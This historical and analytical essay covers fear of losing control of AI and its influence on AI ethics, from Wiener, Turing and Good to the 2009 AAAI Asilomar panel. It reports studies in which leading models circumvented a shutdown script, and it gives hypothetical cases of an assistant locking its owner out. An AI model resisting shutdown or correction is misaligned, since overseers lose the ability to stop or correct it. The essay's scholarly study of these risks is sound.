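# Fear of losing control of AI and its effect on AI ethics

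## What people mean by losing control of AI

In discussions of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system whose actions matter to them. The worry is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review by a large panel of experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. For decades it was mostly a concern of a few scientists and many novelists. Legislators, AI companies and government institutes now write about it too. AI ethics, the study and practice of deciding how people should build and use AI, developed over some of the same years. People use "loss of control" to describe several different fears, so judging whether the fear shaped AI ethics requires knowing which ones they had in mind.

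### Four worries under one name

An AI system may pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. For example, a household assistant told to keep the electricity bill down might switch off the freezer. When the owner tries to switch it back on, the assistant might lock her out of the settings because running the freezer would raise the bill.

A system may also act too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check it, even if it does not resist human control. For example, a shop's pricing software might change ten thousand prices overnight. The manager notices on Monday, after customers have paid, and cannot work out why the software did it.

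People can also hand over control gradually, over years. A family business might let software order the stock, then plan the shifts, then choose the suppliers. By the time the owners dislike the results, the one employee who knew the suppliers has retired, and switching the software off would leave the shelves empty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process across a whole economy, in which each firm delegates because its competitors do, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and shutting the AI off becomes too expensive.

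Finally, people use AI against other people, as when a fraudster clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money. This is misuse, and it counts as loss of control only in the loosest sense, because the software does what its user wants. The distinction blurs if someone deliberately instructs a system to escape human control.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "active" loss of control, where a system works against human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, where people delegate decisions that then become too complex or opaque to supervise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental failures, and an escalating response to a system that is actively undermining its operators.

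People do not agree on how bad a situation must be to count as losing control of AI, so one person may use the phrase for a chatbot that broke its rules and another for human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower bar and defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets the bar lower still by including a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected such definitions and proposed three degrees: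 deviation, which causes some harm but is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as bad as human extinction.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because hardly anyone defines control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could command every AI system they own and still fail to get what they want, just as a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a great harvest. On this view, humans can lose control without any machine gaining it, and to AI far below the level of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task). The definition captures handover well, but it is too broad to identify a particular fear in a particular document.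 As Chin and colleagues accept, loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

### The argument in premises

The scenario of a system that resists correction has a worked-out argument behind it. Stripped down, it runs:

1. People will build AI systems that can plan and act in the world with great competence, because such systems are useful and profitable.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from ours.
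3. Most goals give a system a reason to avoid being stopped.
4. Therefore people may lose control of some of these systems.

Support for the second premise comes from how AI systems are trained. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In one case that the philosopher David Thorstad recounts, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. One agent that always found a coin in the same spot during training still went to that spot after researchers moved the coin. The problem of alignment is making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but alignment is different from control because operators might also control an unaligned system with enough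 safeguards.

The third premise, called instrumental convergence, is that some things, such as money, information and staying switched on, help an agent whatever its final goal is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The premise does not assume that the agent has a survival instinct or any malice.

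In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended the argument to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. He divided it into six premises about the period up to 2070: it becomes possible to build powerful systems that act on goals; there are strong incentives to build them; aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some misaligned systems seek power over people; this scales up to the disempowerment of humanity; and that disempowerment is a catastrophe. He gave each premise a probability and arrived at about 5% for all six together, with a range of about 1% to 40% when he used low and high estimates.

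People who work on AI most often object that highly capable systems are not an urgent concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 1,090 researchers and engineers, of whom 111 answered. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off. These figures are rough because only 10% responded, and the gaps between them are small. The first objection also weakens most as AI becomes more capable.

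Philosophers mostly criticize instrumental convergence instead. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An advanced AI might likewise have many goals, some of which count against disempowering anyone. Thorstad adds that language models already understand moral instructions well. When told to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused the suggestion of giving everybody tumours to speed up the trials. This example is weak support, because a model's answers in a chat are poor evidence of what it would do as an agent with a task to finish. The bank-robbery point is a good one, and defenders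 of the argument need to answer it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines whether power is a convergent goal, meaning one that an agent with randomly drawn values would more likely than not pursue. The random draw represents total ignorance about the agent's goals, so every way of assigning values to the possible outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of it. Tarsney finds that power is convergent under several definitions of "power". But without knowing something about an agent's goals, one often cannot say which of two options gives it more power, so the result predicts less than it seems to. It predicts most for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, which is the case that people worry about. The result does not show that developers will fail to train the tendency out, and Tarsney does not claim that it does.

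*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad attributes most of this resistance to confusion about what the user wanted, and he is probably right for most of the models. But he is arguing against the claim that machines will resist shutdown when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The modest conclusion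 above, that control may fail, depends on a much weaker claim, and he does not expect opponents to contest that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of this kind, on deception, self-preservation, self-copying and other properties that would help a system escape control. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. Most of the results suggested danger, but they came from artificial settings and may not carry over to real use. The review covers only systems available by mid-2025, and it leaves out passive loss of control, so it does not address handover.

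### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research fields address these concerns, and both took shape from the mid-2010s, as companies and public bodies began using AI systems. AI ethics concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as a face-recognition system that works badly on dark skin or an automated refusal of benefits that nobody can appeal. Its standard themes are fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, in particular through loss of control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

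Research on AI ethics and AI safety overlaps more than the disputes between the two fields suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Both sets include work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and how to learn what people value. But when nobody can interpret a model, an ethics researcher typically asks whether the person it turned down can get a usable explanation, while a safety researcher asks whether engineers can see what the model is computing and steer it. Human oversight, the requirement that a person can monitor, override or stop a system, clearly belongs to both fields.

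Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom collaborate or engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of the papers they studied did not engage substantially with the other field. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. They sorted papers by keyword, which could exaggerate the split, but the split was far stronger than when they shuffled the labels at random.

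Some philosophers want to drop the distinction between AI safety and AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should mean preventing any harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. This is a sensible proposal, but using that definition to describe the past would hide that the fear of losing control could lead to a separate, well-funded field and leave AI ethics much as it was.

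### The stories

The imagery is older than either field. LaGrandeur (2020), in *How safe is our reliance on AI, and should we regulate it?*, finds dangerous artificial servants in Greek myth and in medieval tales of talking metal heads. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines after a scholar warned that they were evolving and that people were already becoming dependent on them, which is more or less the handover worry. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and showed manufactured workers revolting against their owners. An essay in The Conversation traces this plot of master and slave through to the *Terminator* films. Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s introduced three laws (do not harm people, obey them, protect yourself, in that order), and most of their plots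 come from the ways such rules misfire. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network starts a nuclear war against humanity. Researchers still refer to these stories. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, for example, cites Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 novel alongside technical papers on resistance to shutdown. The films made violent revolt far more familiar than slow handover, and that affects what people picture when they hear the phrase "losing control of AI".

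### How to tell that a fear had an effect

A company that sets up an ethics board a year after a famous warning about AI may be responding to something else, such as a scandal over biased software or a new law. Timing alone is weak evidence that the warning had an effect, and three other kinds of evidence are stronger.

One kind of evidence is a stated reason in a charter, a letter or the minutes of a meeting. LaGrandeur reports that Elon Musk, who helped to start and fund OpenAI, said he put money into AI companies mainly to "keep an eye on what's going on" because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. Such statements are direct, but founders have an incentive to claim noble motives. Ethical talk can also make a company look responsible and delay binding rules, a practice that critics call ethics washing. A private document written before an announcement is therefore stronger evidence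 than an interview given afterward.

Funding is relatively hard to fake as evidence that fear of losing control of AI has had an effect. If a donor with this fear pays for a research centre, and the grant states that its purpose is to prevent loss of control, the link between the fear and the centre is fairly secure. The recipients may still have other interests and spend the money on them.

The third is wording that drafters kept or deleted. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most capable models must identify and report, and Stix and colleagues point out that an earlier state report on AI policy had mentioned it. In this case the fear appears in the text, and we can trace how it got there. A deletion can be just as informative, since it shows that somebody wanted the passage in and somebody else wanted it out. General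 phrases are harder to interpret. A rule that requires human oversight may come from fear of a machine that people cannot stop, or from the complaint of a benefits claimant who could not reach a person, and only the drafts and the drafters' explanations can show which.

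## Wiener, Turing and Samuel: the first dispute among scientists

Journalists worried about machines taking over before most people had seen a computer. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, a British admiral, said in a speech that it might be possible to build an "electronic brain", and newspapers around the world reported it. The most he promised was that it would play a rather mediocre game of chess. The machines in question did arithmetic, but over the next few years journalists wrote that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". The essay *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press), which collects these passages, also quotes a newspaper that called an early computer of Turing's design "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

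Some of the excitement came from the scientists. Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer, suggested that it might solve philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind. The press also drew on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had come to computing through wartime work on aiming guns. Time magazine described his "mingled alarm and triumph" at the new machines. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main fear in the book, though, was about work, as Time reported in its *Science* pages. He feared that computers would devalue the human brain as earlier machinery had devalued the arm, and that people of ordinary ability would have nothing left to sell.

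Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener worried about misuse. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes his warning that machines "helpless by themselves" could help some people control the rest. In an essay drafted for The New York Times in 1949, Wiener had already raised the idea that a machine might do harm simply by following its orders. According to Pessimists Archive, he wrote that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The essay went unprinted after Wiener declined the editor's request to merge two drafts.

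### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing raised the possibility that machines might take control in two BBC talks in 1951. In one, he argued that if intelligent machines were possible, they would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In the other, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments, and said that even if this worked, people should feel greatly humbled. He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

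Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot reads them as gentle mockery of people who panic about AI, though she grants that the joke has a serious edge. An Oxford University Press essay also treats Turing as a satirist, partly because he cited the satire *Erewhon*. On another reading, Turing was quite serious about the machines and was mocking intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable. He said in the talk that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he had been making versions of the same argument since 1947.

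This last reading seems the most plausible, since people often joke about things they believe. But Turing gave no reason in the talk why machines that surpass us intellectually would also try to take control, or why they would succeed if they tried, and he proposed no way to prevent a takeover.

### Wiener's article of 1960

Wiener offered more of an argument in a December 1959 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. The association's journal, *Science*, printed the text the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He entirely rejected the comforting view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so that they can always step in and change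 its course.

Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to search the record of past games for the weights that best fit the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such programs could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. His argument requires only that a machine be better than its maker at one task, not that it have general intelligence.

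Wiener's next argument depends only on the machine's speed. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it, and criticism after the action is useless. He compared this to driving, where the car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and braked. He also compared it to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he cannot sense where his legs are. Similarly, people can have the power to stop a machine but not know that they should use it.

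Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. He gave no figures, but if it made 100,000 bottles a day and customers bought 60,000, the unsold stock would grow by 40,000 a day. An owner who looked at his accounts twice a year would have about 7 million unsaleable bottles by the time he found out, and he might be bankrupt. The machine worked properly and could have been switched off at any time, but the owner did not know that he should do it. The factory was programmed to maximize bottles when he wanted profit, and he learned of the problem too late. Fixing either fault would have saved him. With weekly accounts, he would have found 280,000 spare bottles and turned the machine down.

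The example helps to explain the most famous sentence in the article. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Later writers treat this as an early statement of the alignment problem. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) does so explicitly, and *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, places it in a line from Butler through Turing to present research. But Wiener's warning is conditional. The purpose has to be right because the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to correct it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the clause about speed, which makes it sound closer to the modern worry than it was.

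Wiener's third case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch the weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write down what counts as winning. If those rules left out something the country cares about, the machine might win under the rules even as the nation was destroyed. This requires a bad scoring rule, a decision too fast for people to review, and a government willing to delegate it, but again not superhuman intelligence.

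Only Wiener's argument about slavery depends on a machine whose intelligence rivals its owner's. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful but still obedient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete obedience could not go together. He imagined a Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and ended up running his master's life. He wrote that as machines became more capable, the takeover Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

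The comparison with an enslaved Greek is the weakest of Wiener's arguments. The Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener did not show that a machine would have any. The modern claim that most goals give a system a reason to avoid being stopped tries to supply that missing step. Wiener also did not think that such machines were close. He expected the brain to remain better at some level of thinking for a long time.

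Newspapers were less careful: Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping about Wiener headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener himself put much more of the blame on people in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave decisions to "Tin Mike", and that if they turned out less smart than their machines, it would be suicide and not murder. He guessed that people were using computers intelligently in about 10% of cases.

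Wiener also said that nobody could take back the knowledge of how to build computers, but that people could still decline to use it, as they had sometimes held back a new weapon. He thought the military needed a system to tell it when *not* to push the button. In the same issue, Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, said that stopping computers would be like trying to stop a river, but that one could build dams. He also said that a computer, like a knife, was dangerous in irresponsible hands. Fano was talking about misuse, whereas Wiener by this time worried mostly about people handing over decisions that they ought to make themselves.

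### Samuel's refutation and the checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program, and he disagreed with nearly everything Wiener had concluded from it. *Science* printed his reply in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the passage. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, everything that comes out of it has been put in by someone. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that he also supplied. It cannot act until somebody has told it how to proceed. According to Samuel, anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

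Both men were arguing about the same kind of program, so it is a good test of their claims. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) explained how Samuel's version worked. Samuel gave the computer a model of the board and programmed it to consider each move and the opponent's possible replies. It could not check everything, because a game contains about 10^40 possible choices, so he added two routines. One stored past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved the way the program judged new positions. By 1964 the program was beating him consistently.

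Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the instructions and the games played, the claim is true but gives no reassurance, because the programmer may not know what will follow. If it covers only what the programmer foresaw and intended, the claim would be reassuring, but Samuel's own program refutes it. He supplied the board, the rules and the method of learning, but he did not choose the values that the program ended up giving to different features of a position, and he could not have predicted its moves, since he kept losing to it.

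Samuel's point about genies fails for a similar reason. The genies and talismans in Wiener's article are dangerous mainly because they grant exactly what people ask for. In the bottle factory, too, a machine with no will could ruin the owner by faithfully carrying out its instructions. Samuel thought he was answering Wiener by saying that machines have no will and only follow instructions, but most of Wiener's arguments start from that premise.

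However, Wiener claimed too much for the program. It only played checkers, and Samuel could switch it off whenever he liked. He lost only the ability to foresee its moves, and at first even the defeats were reversible. Wiener said in 1964 that the machine had beaten its inventor systematically "until he learned a little more about checkers". Losing foresight matters when the moves have consequences that nobody can reverse, which moves in checkers do not. The program therefore supports Wiener's claim that a machine can surprise its maker, but gives little support to the claim that people will lose control of one.

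Samuel gave Fortune a further argument. He said the program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Instructing a machine to be intelligent, he argued, takes a higher order of understanding than the machine itself shows, so people would necessarily stay on top. This was reasonable to believe in 1964, but it has turned out to be wrong. Engineers now train systems that outperform them at many tasks and whose workings they cannot explain.

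He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a billion billion dollars, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But Burck's own figures, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give a total of roughly 10 billion dollars.

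Burck also discussed a *Science* article by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that continued the less dramatic half of Wiener's case. They warned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge, and that a machine's neat answers tempt people to skip the value judgments. Burck thought this worth hearing but one-sided. He argued that competition would keep people in charge, because a company that left its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts the opposite, that each firm will delegate because its competitors do. Which prediction is right presumably depends on whether the machine's judgment is worse than the manager's, as it obviously was in 1964.

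Samuel never changed his mind. In a commentary sent to a mathematician in Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and of blaming the computer for people's failings. He contrasted this with an earlier, more level-headed Wiener, who had written around 1952 that the machine's dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any will of its own. The contrast is not very convincing, because Wiener's bottle factory is an example of human stupidity, and he made much the same point more plainly in the 1964 interview. Samuel was right that the automatic factory had arrived more slowly than Wiener expected and that computers had meanwhile done a lot of good, but neither fact addresses the argument about what happens when people delegate decisions that they cannot check in time.

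### Good and the intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that does depend on superhuman intelligence. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, where Samuel worked, Good (1959) said that once a machine is good enough it can design a better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the machines' handling of the problem would determine whether the result was Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

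Good set out the reasoning more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

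Much of the argument follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. It doesn't follow that each new design improves on the last by as much as the one before, or that the process is fast, and later reviewers have concentrated on this. Samuel's objection applies earlier, because if instructing a machine takes more intelligence than the machine will have, people can never build the first one. Good had already suggested a way round this in 1962. He proposed building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times as much to reach that of a baby, and then educating it. This avoids Samuel's objection because a machine that learns doesn't need a teacher who already knows everything it will know.

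Despite his proviso about docility, Good wanted people to hurry. He opened the paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine *early*. He also took the danger seriously, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he suggested that somebody should start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. The proposal was a direct response to the fear of losing control, but nobody seems to have acted on it at the time.

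### Computer ethics and Weizenbaum

People began to organize around the ethics of computing in these years, but for other reasons. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and had a special interest group on computers and society from 1969. The computer scientist Donn Parker campaigned for professional ethics from 1968. According to Müller, the early debate was about how people who work with computers should behave, and the worries of the 1960s were privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. He connects the wider unease about technology to the atomic bomb and nuclear power. In Germany, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked in 1968 how individuals could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers", by which he meant human powers. Soon afterwards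 he became founding director of a research institute on life in a technical world.

Wiener nevertheless came to be regarded as a founder of computer ethics, and the philosopher Terrell Bynum in particular traces the field back to him. This is well supported as intellectual history. In his books of 1948 and 1950, Wiener raised the questions about work and political power that computer ethics later took up, and in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, he tied power to control and the evaluation of human purposes to ethics. The claim that he caused the field to develop is much weaker. The guidelines of 1966 addressed the conduct of professionals, and nothing in Müller's account suggests that the people who wrote them were afraid of learning machines. Computer ethics inherited mainly Wiener's concerns about unemployment and misuse.

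Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came closer to the older fear. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts that in 1966 his secretary, who had watched him build the program, began using it and soon asked him to leave the room so that she could have privacy. He was disturbed by how readily people credited a program with feelings, and feared that they would come to trust computers over their own judgment.

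In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should never give computers certain tasks. Just Tech's piece of the same title summarizes his distinction between deciding, a calculation that can eventually be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment and draws on emotion and other non-mathematical factors. In his view, computers will always lack the necessary compassion and wisdom, so important decisions must stay with people even if artificial intelligence turns out to be possible.

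John McCarthy of Stanford, who had helped coin the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He saw it as "new left" politics and an attack on science, and listed among its main points that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that he had written the opposite, since he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer might become. He had argued that a machine without a human life would have an intelligence alien to some human affairs. He did accept the second point on McCarthy's list, that there are tasks people should not program computers to do.

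In the test case, psychotherapy, McCarthy saw no objection to using a machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does harm. He feared that a patient whose therapist was a machine would come to see himself as an object. He offered no evidence for this claim, though it needs some. But his objection differed from everything Wiener and Samuel had argued about, because it concerned what delegating decisions to machines does to people. A better machine would remove the objection that it will decide wrongly, but it might worsen the effect on people, because more of them would use it.

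The review also objected, fairly, to Weizenbaum's claim that people who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do". McCarthy found this menacing because applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum said he meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts to settle moral questions. That may be enough for an individual, but it is not much help to a hospital or government that has to write down which decisions a machine may make. Buchanan (1976), also from Stanford, was less hostile than McCarthy. He wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that even readers whom the book did not alarm could use it to sharpen their moral criteria.

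## The AI profession's own inquiry, 2008 to 2016

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Almost forty years earlier, Good had proposed a new association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. The panel's terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, include "a review and response to concerns about the potential for loss of human control". The fear's effect is clearer here than in the professional guidelines of the 1960s, because the panel's founding document mentions the fear.

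### Joy, Kurzweil and the singularity

Many of these concerns came from outside AI research. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had published his in Wired magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traces his alarm to 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil told him that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil looked forward to this, but Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

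A passage that Kurzweil quoted in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* troubled Joy most. It describes the handover worry, in which people come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide", even though nobody deliberately surrenders power and no machine seizes it. Readers had to turn the page to learn that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

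Joy's own argument was mostly about things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism, a microscopic machine or a robot that can reproduce may spread out of control. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and thought it a small step from there to a robot species. This is the weakest part of the essay, because faster hardware does not mean that anybody can write the software. Joy admitted that in decades of designing software and chips he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He also feared misuse, since a small group could do harm with knowledge alone, without a rare material such as uranium.

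Joy saw only one realistic remedy, which he called relinquishment. People should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and kept a large secret programme. Joy himself pointed out another difficulty, that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses.

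Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz", and Joy repeated his case on CNN. But none of the panel's own documents names him as a reason it was set up. The terms of reference cite Good and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the "singularity", a moment when smarter-than-human machines change the world so fast that the human era ends. The chairs' later report names Kurzweil. Joy does appear in the press coverage. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), in The New York Times, lists him among the scientists who found Vinge's vision plausible and unnerving. He probably contributed to the general alarm, but there is better evidence for Kurzweil's influence.

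Horvitz told the newspaper he had acted because he felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment", given how vocal the worried technologists had become. He compared their ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

### The panel at Asilomar

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all were AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, so they were in effect assessing the dangers of their own work. Wallach and Allen, two specialists in machine ethics (the study of how to make machines behave morally), remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from their field had taken part.

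The panel divided into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired one on the pace of progress, public concerns, control and guidelines. Milind Tambe chaired one that was meant to consider the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired one on ethical and legal questions. By the time the chairs reported, Tambe's subject had become "shorter-term challenges", and the chairs published no estimate of when disruptive advances might arrive.

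After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genes between organisms. They had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting produced guidelines under which the work could continue. Paul Berg, who organized the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as he thought it had against genetically modified food.

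Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, accepted the parallel with the biologists' 1975 meeting only in part. They too wanted scientists to take social responsibility, and they hoped for a report as short and readable as the one from 1975. But they said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a great place to think. The biologists had also faced an urgent problem during a moratorium on research, while AI had made gradual progress that its researchers called somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgency came from people outside the field. Selman later added that the biologists could protect the public by physically containing their experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition.

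### What the panel concluded

In an interim report published in August 2009, Horvitz and Selman described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup thought that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems and opportunities. It suggested telling people that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention to shorter-term challenges that someone could act on.

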